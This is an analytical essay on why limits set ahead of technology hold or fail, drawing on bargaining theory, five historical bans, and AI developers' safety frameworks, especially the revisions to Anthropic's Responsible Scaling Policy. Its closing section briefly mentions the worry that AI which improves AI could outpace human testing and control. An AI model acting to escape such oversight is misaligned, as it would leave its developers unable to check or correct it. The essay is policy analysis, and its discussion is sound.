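When a limit starts to bind, researchers have already received the 500 for accepting it but have yet to lose the 2,000. If nothing else had changed, they would want to drop it. Whether it survives depends on what has developed around it since they accepted it.

One possibility is that people can't agree on where else to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He starts from bargains in which both sides would accept any of several outcomes rather than have no deal. Each side knows that both could concede a little more, so there seems to be no reason to stop at any particular point. They tend to settle on an outcome that stands out because it is simple, unique or familiar, which economists now call a focal point. Schelling defends an arbitrary stopping place by asking "If not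 here, where?" A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep conceding.

He applied the same reasoning to limits in war. An army that has fallen back to a river can expect the enemy to believe it will fight there, even if the river is no great obstacle. Both sides respect a limit in large part because they doubt they would find another if they gave it up. In a later book, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling contrasts "no gas", which is simple, with "some gas", which raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

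By this standard the fourteen-day rule is a middling focal point. The equivalent of "no gas" would be a ban on all embryo research. Schelling thought limits were hard to hold when they differed only by degree from the alternatives, as day fourteen does from day thirteen. But fourteen days is exactly two weeks, it falls close to a visible landmark in the embryo's development, and several organisations had adopted it before the Warnock committee did. Schelling thought such precedents had far more influence than their logical importance justified.

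Schelling's argument also suggests that the rule would be in most danger if people agreed on a single alternative, because they would then know where the argument would end if they gave up fourteen days. In 1984 people proposed many different limits, but now 28 days is the leading alternative. Schelling was mainly concerned with enemies who could hardly talk to each other, though, and members of a parliament can discuss a new limit at length. He believed that focal points still mattered when people could talk, but less.

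A limit may also last because changing a statute is hard. Buchanan and Tullock observed that reaching a decision takes more time and effort as more people have to agree, and that the effort rises steeply when almost everyone must, because each person can then hold out for large concessions. A British government needs only a majority, but it also needs parliamentary time and a minister willing to use it on embryo research.

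For researchers, the risk of losing what they already have may matter more than the effort of getting the limit extended. Suppose permission to study the first two weeks is worth 10,000 to them, and they see one chance in four that a bill to extend the limit would end with Parliament banning the research. Their expected loss would be 2,500 and their gain at most 2,000, so they would leave the limit alone even though extending it would be worth a good deal to them. This example puts numbers on Warnock's worry about a slippery slope. It also shows how a limit can survive among people who no longer believe in it, as long as they fear what might replace it.

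Making a limit hard to change may not help it in the long run. Levy, Young and Zürn (1996), in *The Study of International Regimes*, suggest that international arrangements with no good procedure for revising their rules can be brittle when circumstances change. But they expect an arrangement with many specific, connected rules to become resilient if it survives its first challenges, because the rules support one another. The fourteen-day rule has both characteristics, since only Parliament can revise it and it belongs to a dense system of licences, inspections and consents. Both ideas were hypotheses that researchers had mostly not tested.

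People also build careers and organisations around a limit, which gives them some reason to keep it. Inspectors learn to check it, ethics committees write it into their forms, and scientists choose problems they can solve within it. A biologist who has spent ten years developing embryo models has less to gain from being allowed to study embryos at day twenty than one who has been waiting to do so. But this support is not fully dependable. The British regulator's licensing work would continue under a 28-day rule, so it has no need to defend the fourteen-day limit, and it has recommended the change.

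Concern for reputation should do more to keep people obeying a limit than to prevent the limit from being changed. A scientist who secretly broke the fourteen-day rule could lose a career over one experiment, but one who openly asks Parliament for a longer limit risks much less.

### What might undo it

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why even a wise, well-informed and far-sighted government may abandon a good rule. Their example, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but if people do build, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so unless the law forbids building, they build houses there and the government then pays for the dams.

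This is time inconsistency, in which the best plan today includes a promise that it will later be best to break. Patents have the same problem. An inventor needs the promise of protection before doing the work, but once the invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government withdrew the protection. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a government that takes the whole future into account at every step can go wrong, because nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of its choice affected what they did earlier.

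The embryo limit resembles these cases in one way. The promise of a limit helped win support for the Act from people who disliked the research. A later Parliament that considered only future effects might see a benefit in allowing research until day twenty and treat that support as already secured, like the houses on the flood plain. If those supporters had foreseen this, they might have withheld their support.

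Public support is less permanent than a house, however, because people who feel cheated can turn against the research. A Parliament that expects this has a continuing reason to keep the promise. Changing a rule because of new information is also not inconsistent. In Kydland and Prescott's examples, the government learns nothing new and breaks its promise anyway. A useful test is whether the original parties would have written the exception into the bargain if they had thought of it. Some who accepted fourteen days would probably have agreed to "unless much more can be learned later", and some certainly would not.

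Lawmakers could write such exceptions down in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explanation of the theory from one of America's regional central banks, points out that a rule can be as blunt as "no flood relief, period" or can specify beforehand how the government will respond to different events. A limit that stated what evidence would justify moving it would be harder to attack as out of date, and a change made on those terms would break no promise. But lawmakers would have to agree on the terms first, so such a limit would be harder to adopt than one that left the future vague.

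A limit is also harder to sustain when one side expects to grow stronger. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models two parties repeatedly dividing a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The more likely they are to meet again, the worse the problem, because the side that is weaker now can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. In 1985 opponents of embryo research had a large majority in the Commons, and by 1990 they had lost it. If a limit would bind only decades later, these opponents had to depend on the restraint of people they might by then have little power over.

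By the mid-1990s, many scholars of international law had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement wasn't very important. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who cuts the budget for orchestra rehearsals. She is delighted to hear no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that made no cuts, but she hasn't noticed that her orchestras have switched to easier music.

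They therefore measure an agreement by its depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more reason to cheat on deeper agreements, so these need stronger penalties. In one of their calculations, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can hold them to a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

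Depth is hard to measure for a limit set ahead of technology. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing an agreement either with the situation when the parties signed it or with the existing trend. The fourteen-day rule had no depth compared with the situation in 1984, but it had some compared with the trend, because embryo culture was likely to improve, though nobody knew how fast.

By the orchestra argument, the rule's record before 2016 is no evidence that it would hold under pressure, because embryologists could not yet have broken it. The argument has less force after that. Governments choose easy treaties because they know they will have to keep them, but the scientists now working under the fourteen-day rule didn't choose it, and it became demanding without anyone deciding that it should. If they go on obeying it, that will be better evidence that a demanding limit can hold than a state's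 compliance with a treaty it designed to be easy. Downs and colleagues would expect the first violations in places with no penalties.

### What other limits should show

The embryo rule can't test these ideas by itself, since it is a single case and anyone can fit a theory to one case. Other limits could show that they are wrong. If the reasoning above is right:

1. Limits should meet less resistance from the people they restrict when the technology is decades away than when it is a year or two away. If developers accept costly limits just as readily at the last minute, the cost model is missing something important.
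2. Serious pressure for change should begin when the limit starts to bind, and should grow with what people could gain by crossing it. The age of the limit should matter much less.
3. A limit that the restricted party can rewrite alone should give way sooner than one that needs a legislature or the consent of a rival. This is probably the easiest prediction to check, because organisations that rewrite their own rules usually leave both versions behind.
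4. When people do move a limit, they should jump to another conspicuous stopping place. A string of small extensions would count against Schelling.
5. People should find ways around a limit before they repeal it, because a substitute that the wording doesn't cover spares them the trouble and risk of changing the law. The text of a limit should therefore outlast its scope.
6. Once a limit binds, obedience should fall where nobody can punish a violation. If it stays high for many years without penalties of any kind, including damage to careers, then Downs and colleagues have overrated enforcement.
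7. Two limits with equally strong laws, penalties and supporters should be about equally likely to survive, even if one was free to adopt and the other was costly from the start. Early adoption should help only by allowing time for those defences to develop, so a limit adopted a few months before it binds should get almost no benefit from having been free.

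## How have other limits set ahead of technology fared?

Since at least 1899, governments have banned some technologies before anyone could use them properly. Five of these bans offer a rough test of the reasoning above: those on bombing from the air, nuclear weapons in orbit, mining in Antarctica, lasers that blind soldiers, and changes to human genes that pass to later generations. The ban on bombing failed within a decade. The other four still have their original wording, but the temptation to break them has varied widely, and two of them banned technology that already existed.

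### Bombs from balloons, 1899

In December 1898 the Russian government circulated a programme for a peace conference at The Hague. One item was a proposed ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons on a small scale in earlier wars, and people were speculating about what aircraft might do in later ones, according to the historical note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. The conference adopted the ban on 29 July 1899.

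*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* (International Committee of the Red Cross) takes up less than a page. It covers balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", which was broad enough to include aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew one. In this respect it was better drafted than the fourteen-day rule, whose wording doesn't cover embryo models.

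In other ways the promise was narrow. It lasted five years and applied only in wars between states that had joined. It lapsed as soon as a state that hadn't joined entered the war, and any state could leave on a year's notice.

Armies that gave up bombing from balloons in 1899 lost very little, because balloons drift with the wind. The ban lasted five years, from September 1900 to September 1905. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* shows that China ratified it in November 1904, when it had less than ten months left.

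The first Zeppelin flew in 1900 and the Wrights' aeroplane in 1903. By the time a second conference met at The Hague in 1907, these advances had made many states, especially the great powers, more reluctant to give up air attack. The conference did agree on a new ban, to last "to the close of the Third Peace Conference" (*Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1915). But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign it, and Austria-Hungary signed without ratifying. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify.

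In November 1911 an Italian pilot carried out the first air raid by aeroplane, dropping small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. Italy broke no promise, because its earlier commitment not to bomb from the air had expired and it had not made a new one. The 1907 version of the ban could not apply between Britain and Germany in the First World War because Germany had never joined it.

The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration never expired and is still formally in force. In 119 years it has had no visible effect on air warfare, which makes it the clearest example of how little the survival of a limit's wording can mean.

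Some delegates in 1907 wanted a permanent ban on air attack but could not get it. The conference instead added the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that the rule covered bombardment from the air. This protected certain targets and left states free to use aircraft against everything else, which the great powers found much easier to accept.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967

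In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026) reports that the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites in orbit at the time or launched in the following weeks. The Soviet Union was running similar tests. In 1963 a treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in space, and a United Nations resolution urged states not to deploy nuclear weapons there. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* says the resolution prepared the way for the 1967 treaty of that name.

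Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty made the commitment binding. States that join agree not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way.

This limit was barely ahead of the technology, if at all. Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*, a page on a space-tracking website, dates both superpowers' ability to put a nuclear weapon in orbit to the mid-1960s. The page is a weak source for a military capability, but the claim is plausible because both countries were already launching people into orbit and bringing them back.

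The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little under the Outer Space Treaty because they kept a better weapon, the ballistic missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty does not prohibit ballistic missiles that carry nuclear warheads through space. A missile can reach its target in about half an hour from a silo that its owner can guard and repair. A bomb in orbit passes over a given city only at certain times, and a fault in it may be impossible to fix. The Soviet Union also came close to the treaty's limit in the late 1960s, when it tested a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing a circuit. The American government's view was that this did not breach the treaty.

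Orbit was a poor place to keep a bomb meant for cities, but it may be more useful for a bomb meant to destroy satellites, and there are now many more of those. Cotterell cites a European Space Agency estimate of about 15,800 working satellites, which support navigation, banking and military warning systems. A country that relied on satellites less than its rivals did might see an advantage in threatening all of them at once. If so, that country gives up more by keeping the treaty now than it did when everyone agreed to it almost sixty years ago.

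In 2024 the United States alleged that Russia was developing such a weapon. Russia denied this and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed Article IV. On 23 November 2026, three German news organisations reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Russia had supposedly built the satellite several years earlier and was keeping it near Moscow. German officials would not confirm the reports. Russia's embassy in Berlin called them propaganda and said Russia strictly observes the treaty.

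Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, was also sceptical. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) quotes him as saying he doesn't think there is evidence that Russia is putting anything nuclear in orbit. The public case for an imminent breach is worth taking seriously but inconclusive, since it consists of unnamed officials' assessments, relayed by journalists, and the earlier American allegation.

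No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But the Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for checking what a satellite carries, so compliance is harder to confirm than a laboratory's compliance with the fourteen-day rule. Three think tanks concluded in November 2026 that verification would be difficult but feasible, for example through inspections before launch.

Russia could leave the treaty openly by giving a year's notice, but it says it complies. The limit is holding unless the allegations are true, in which case Russia has judged that a secret breach would do it less harm than an open exit. Embryologists have less reason to keep a breach secret, because a scientist has to publish an experiment to gain anything from it, whereas a government may gain from a weapon it denies having.

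### Mining in Antarctica, 1991

The states that run Antarctica came close to permitting mines there. They adopted a convention in June 1988, after six years of negotiation, that would have allowed mining under controls. It could not take effect unless every state with a territorial claim joined. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign, and France joined the opposition that August. The governments then negotiated a ban in less than a year of formal meetings, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. They adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

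It is hard to say what governments gave up when they banned mining in Antarctica in 1991. They had spent six years negotiating over mining there, which suggests they thought someone might eventually want to do it. But nobody was mining there at the time, nearly all the rock lies under ice, and companies could get the same minerals more cheaply elsewhere. No commercial mine has opened in the 35 years since. The ban may have prevented one, but economics alone could explain that, so the ban has probably not yet been binding.

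The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. What changes that year is the procedure for amending it. Until then, removing the ban requires the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the countries that take decisions about Antarctica. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol came into force, any one of them can call a review conference. The conference could adopt a change by a majority of all the parties, if that majority included three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. The change would take effect only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties had ratified it, including every member of the 1991 group. It would also have to include a binding legal system for deciding whether mining was acceptable and on what conditions.

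Each of the 1991 states therefore keeps a veto that seems almost as strong as the unanimity rule, though Article 25, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), also lets parties withdraw. If a conference adopts a change and it has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. So if a conference voted for mining in 2048 and one of the 1991 states refused to ratify, a government that wanted to mine could be outside the protocol by 2053.

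Under this arrangement, most of the protection comes from the vote. A country that wanted to mine would first have to persuade three-quarters of the old group to support a change. After that, a single country's veto could keep the ban in force for those who stayed, but it could not stop the others from leaving. The negotiators did at least decide in advance how a later generation could reopen the question, which the British Parliament did not do for embryo research.

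The parties reaffirmed the mining ban in 2016 and again in Helsinki in 2023, when they also tried to correct the belief that it expires. *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, a report in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, warns that the ban is still open to pressure. The reaffirmations appear sincere, but like embryologists' acceptance of the fourteen-day limit in 1984, they were made before the limit constrained anyone. States' commitment to the ban will be tested when mining in Antarctica becomes profitable.

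### Lasers that blind, 1995

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account from inside the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a few governments interested in the weapons opposed the ban. Most others barely discussed it because they thought such weapons were science fiction. Two further Swedish attempts, at the United Nations, met the same indifference.

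States did not agree on the ban in 1986, even though the technology was still distant and a limit would have required little of most of them. That distance also made the ban seem pointless. The few states with something to lose resisted, and hardly any others thought overruling them was worth the trouble.

Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on whether armies were likely to acquire blinding lasers, what the lasers did to the eye, and how blindness compared with other wounds. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Most of the experts favoured a treaty, but governments were focused on landmines. They called a review conference on conventional weapons to deal with those, and Sweden had to press hard to get even the possibility of a laser ban onto the agenda.

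Governments became interested when blinding laser weapons went on sale. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair and advertised in its sales leaflet that the weapon could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The United States Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, that could permanently blind a person from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these products reduced the indifference of ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if ever.

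In January 1995 the United States was the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any ban on blinding laser weapons. Its army had sent prototypes of two laser weapons to the Gulf War but never used them. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, and on 1 September his department reversed its position. On 12 October it cancelled a different laser weapon, which was mounted on a rifle. The department had expected that programme to cost $250 million and had only just awarded the first production contract. The conference adopted the ban the next day.

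Unlike the embryologists of 1984, the Americans therefore gave up a weapon they already had, but they didn't think it was worth much. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

States also kept the lasers they valued, for measuring distances and guiding weapons. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995, Legal Tools Database) forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently. It exempts blinding as a side effect, and the United States insisted that the exemption include lasers aimed at optical equipment. Campaigners objected that a laser aimed at binoculars can still destroy the eye behind them. The Federation of American Scientists adds that states may go on developing and stockpiling blinding lasers, and that the protocol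 provides for no inspections or sanctions.

No army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon since then, which is surprising given how little enforcement there has been. But if Lodal was right about military demand, most armies would not have adopted them anyway.

### Heritable genome editing, 1997

In April 1997 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain. Article 13 allows doctors to change a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of that person's descendants. Biologists could already make heritable changes in mice, but their methods failed too often for any responsible doctor to try them on a human embryo. CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, did not arrive until 2012.

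The states that joined gave up nothing their doctors could do in 1997, yet Britain, Germany, China and the United States never signed. The later attempts took place in China and the United States.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had altered three embryos to try to make the children immune to HIV, according to a WIRED article reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025). Other scientists immediately condemned the work, saying the technique was too new for human reproduction and the change was an enhancement. China had official guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors instead charged He with illegal medical practice, and he served three years in prison.

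Within six years of the new tool's arrival, one determined scientist had done what the convention forbids, in a country it did not bind. The reaction showed that many scientists outside Europe accepted a similar limit. That reaction came too late to prevent the births, but not many scientists then did the same.

Companies took longer to appear. NPR (2025) reported in August on the first to announce that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies, a New York start-up founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie. American regulations prohibited editing embryos that could become babies, though some observers thought the Trump administration might relax them. Specialist opinion was moving the other way, and in May three international associations in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium.

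Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed soon after introducing its scientific advisers in October. A Californian rival, Bootstrap Bio, stopped work late in 2025. The reasons were money and internal conflict, according to another WIRED article that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced in 2026, so the closures owe little to the law. In March 2026 Tie started a new company, Origin Genomics, and promised to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the company was testing its gene-repair method on cells in New York, hoping to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

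The medical demand is smaller than this activity may suggest. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help the few couples who can't produce an unaffected embryo. Parents who wanted taller or cleverer children would be a much larger market, but nobody knows how to edit embryos for those traits safely. If someone learns how, the limit will face far more pressure than it has so far.

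### The five cases compared

| Limit | Years until feasible | Value of the forbidden activity | Who could change the rule | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air, 1899 | Possible but useless from balloons; 12 years to the first raid by aeroplane | Low at first, then very high | Nobody had to; it ended after five years unless states renewed it | Expired in 1905; most great powers stayed out of the renewal |
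| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Probably none | Low against cities; perhaps rising against satellites | Member states by amendment; any can leave on a year's notice | Text unchanged; no known breach, but serious allegations |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Unknown; no commercial mine after 35 years | Unknown, apparently low so far | All Consultative Parties; from 2048 also a review conference, with vetoes and an exit | Text unchanged; hardly tested |
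| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None; prototypes existed | Low, according to the Pentagon | Member states by agreement; any can leave | Text unchanged; no known regular use |
| Heritable genome editing, 1997 | 15 years to CRISPR; 21 to the first babies | High for a few families; possibly large for enhancement | Member states by amendment; never bound China or the United States | Text unchanged; babies born in China, companies active in the United States |

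The ban on air attack failed even though states adopted it twelve years before the first aeroplane raid, while the ban on lasers has lasted without any head start. This is what one would expect if adopting a limit early helps only by giving people time to put protections in place. The ban on air attack ran for only five years, which left almost no time for this, and nobody used that time to set up inspections or penalties.

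The value of the forbidden activity better explains how the limits fared. Governments valued bombing more than any other activity in the table, and the limit on bombing was the only one to collapse. This explanation risks being circular, since it is easy to call bombing valuable because states went on to do so much of it. But people judged the value of both bombing and blinding before they could know how the limits would fare. The great powers declined to renew the ban on bombing four years before the first raid, and Lodal dismissed the military value of blinding while the protocol was still new.

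The cases also support the prediction that pressure on a limit depends on what people could gain by crossing it, not on the limit's age. The balloon ban was in trouble after eight years, by which time aircraft had improved. No one made a serious public allegation of a planned breach of the space treaty for more than half a century, and by then satellites had become far more tempting targets. Companies that wanted to edit embryos appeared after CRISPR, when the Oviedo Convention was already more than 25 years old.

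These cases give weaker support to the prediction that limits meet less resistance when the technology is distant. States accepted the balloon ban in 1899 and resisted it in 1907, as predicted, but the attempt to ban blinding lasers failed in 1986 and succeeded in 1995, when the technology was closer. This may be because a limit needs supporters as well as weak opposition, and a distant danger attracts few supporters. Sweden also had no immediate benefit to offer, whereas the British settlement gave embryologists secure permission to work.

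People did find ways around limits without repealing them. The Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit is a good example. The American exemption for lasers aimed at optical equipment is similar, except that it was part of the ban from the start. Another part of the theory is that people who abandon one limit will move to another obvious stopping place. The only relevant case is air war, where the delegates of 1907 fell back on protecting undefended towns, a limit that armies already recognised.

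The evidence is mixed on whether limits need penalties to hold. He Jiankui edited embryos in a country whose guidelines carried no criminal penalty, which is roughly where one would expect the first violation. Yet the laser protocol has no sanctions and the space treaty has no inspectors, and no breach of either has been proven. Fear of retaliation may explain the space treaty's record, since a state that put a bomb in orbit could expect its rivals to do the same. The laser protocol's record is more likely due to states having little interest in the weapons it bans.

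A limit that the restricted party can rewrite alone should be the first to give way, but these treaties test that prediction only indirectly. Any government could end its part in the balloon ban by doing nothing, and most of the great powers did. Governments would need a very large majority to lift the Antarctic mining ban. The two outcomes fit the prediction, but bombing was also far more valuable than Antarctic ore, and two cases are too few to show whether the exit rules or the value of the activity mattered more.

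### What five chosen cases cannot show

Four of the five texts survive, but this sample can't show how often such limits survive in general, because these are well-known cases chosen after their outcomes were clear. People are more likely to remember a limit that lasted or failed dramatically than one that faded. Most limits on machines that nobody managed to build have been forgotten, as have most proposals that never became limits.

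On the same day in 1899, the Hague conference also adopted a ban on projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. It had no expiry date, and both France and Germany joined. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. If the gas ban replaced the Antarctic mining ban in the table, two of the five limits would have collapsed in war, and the set would look much less encouraging.

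It is just as misleading to credit a limit with restraint when nobody wanted to do what it forbade. The Antarctic ban probably holds nobody back today, and the laser ban may have stopped doing so soon after the Pentagon lost interest. The space treaty may have held nobody back for decades. That leaves bombing and genome editing as the cases in which people clearly wanted to do what was forbidden. Most of the great powers never renewed their promise not to bomb, and the people who set out to edit embryos worked in countries that had never joined the convention. No government in either case had to keep a promise made in advance once it had a strong reason to break it.

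Four of these limits also restrict governments, which can build weapons in secret and answer to no higher authority, while the fourteen-day rule restricts scientists, who need licences, donated embryos and somewhere to publish. A better test would begin with every limit proposed in a given period, including Sweden's failed attempts of the 1970s and 1980s, and record what each would have required the parties to give up, as judged before anyone knew how it would turn out.

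## What happened when AI developers reached thresholds they had set in advance?

Since 2023 three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that describes dangerous abilities a future model might have and links these thresholds to safeguards. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, whereas a government can leave a treaty but can't rewrite it alone. Companies usually publish both the old and new versions. Some models have since reached the thresholds, or come so close that the company decided to act as though they had.

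The companies mostly added the safeguards they had promised. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, apparently without ever having acted on it.

### How a frontier safety framework works

To set a capability threshold, the company starts from a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and identifies what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with an ordinary science degree significant help in making such a weapon.

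The company then lists the safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model with that ability or, in some cases, before training it further. Some are security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others restrict what users can do, for example by blocking questions about how to grow a pathogen. Staff test each new model for the ability, usually with a safety margin so that they are warned before it reaches the threshold.

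The weak point of these thresholds is the test for whether a model has reached them. Embryologists can count the days an embryo has developed, but nobody can directly measure how much a chatbot would help a terrorist, because the experiment would be a crime. Developers rely on substitutes, such as exam questions or trials in which volunteers plan an attack with and without the model's help. A low score is fairly good evidence that the model is safe, but a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule out the danger.

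The company also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, but developers still do most of the drafting.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, defining AI Safety Levels modelled on those used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at level 2, because any advice they gave on weapons was too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

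No model then came near level 3, so the promise stopped nothing at the time. But Anthropic expected that to change soon. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. The embryologists of 1984 had no similar estimate of when the fourteen-day limit would bind. The earlier discounting arithmetic implies that a limit that will bind in two years is almost as hard to accept as one that binds today.

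Anthropic probably benefited immediately from its promise to pause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that rivals took more interest in such practices once candidates mentioned them. Amodei doesn't single out the pause, but it was the best-known part of the policy.

Anthropic first switched on its Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, twenty months after publishing its policy. Its tests had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the Level 3 threshold. They could not rule this out for Opus 4, though Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed it. The new safeguards included automatic filters that check conversations for help with weapons, and more than a hundred security controls. They were ready by the time the model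 was, so Anthropic did not need to pause.

Anthropic kept this limit, but partly by lowering the security standard it had to meet. Its level 3 standard had covered employees who might try to steal the weights. On 14 May, eight days before the release, when the standard would take effect, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew attention to the change and its timing. Stopping a determined insider is very hard, and Anthropic may have been right to leave that problem to a later level.

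### The pledge withdrawn

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer committed it to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which contain the more demanding measures. Anthropic says of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In exchange, the company promised regular risk reports, outside reviews and a public roadmap of safety goals. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

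Anthropic's reasons included "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had had both benefits and shortcomings. The company had found that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was harder than expected, and it thought no company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments.

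The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some decided no AI company's safety promises could be trusted. Before the policy changed, Anthropic employees had repeatedly told at least one sceptical outsider that it was binding.

Anthropic's main argument has some merit, because if it had stopped alone, its competitors would have carried on and the world might not have been much safer. But that was just as true in 2023. By 2026 the next thresholds were close, and Anthropic would have had to give up much more to stop.

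The exceptions Anthropic wrote into its policy also count against it. In 2023 it allowed a very narrow one, saying it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 it treated ordinary competition as sufficient reason to loosen its restrictions.

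So the critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise, although it did so openly and had always reserved the right to amend the policy. It has continued to amend the policy since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI-accelerated research in October 2024. The worry is that AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can test or control it. A model Anthropic released that month could fix about half of the software bugs in a standard test, so it was useful to programmers but far from able to run a research programme.

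Anthropic's 2024 policy used "dramatic acceleration" to mean two years' worth of progress in one. The company measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It estimated that the best models' effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was growth of about 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. A March 2025 version of the policy required at least level 4 security, which meant protecting a model's weights from state-level attackers, once the model could cause such an acceleration.

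The current policy still requires a doubling, but Anthropic has changed how it judges one. According to Zinner, the company now compares the pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. A doubling caused only by extra staff or computing power therefore no longer counts. These changes make the threshold harder to reach but bring it closer to what Anthropic was worried about, so "more precise" is a fairer description than "looser".

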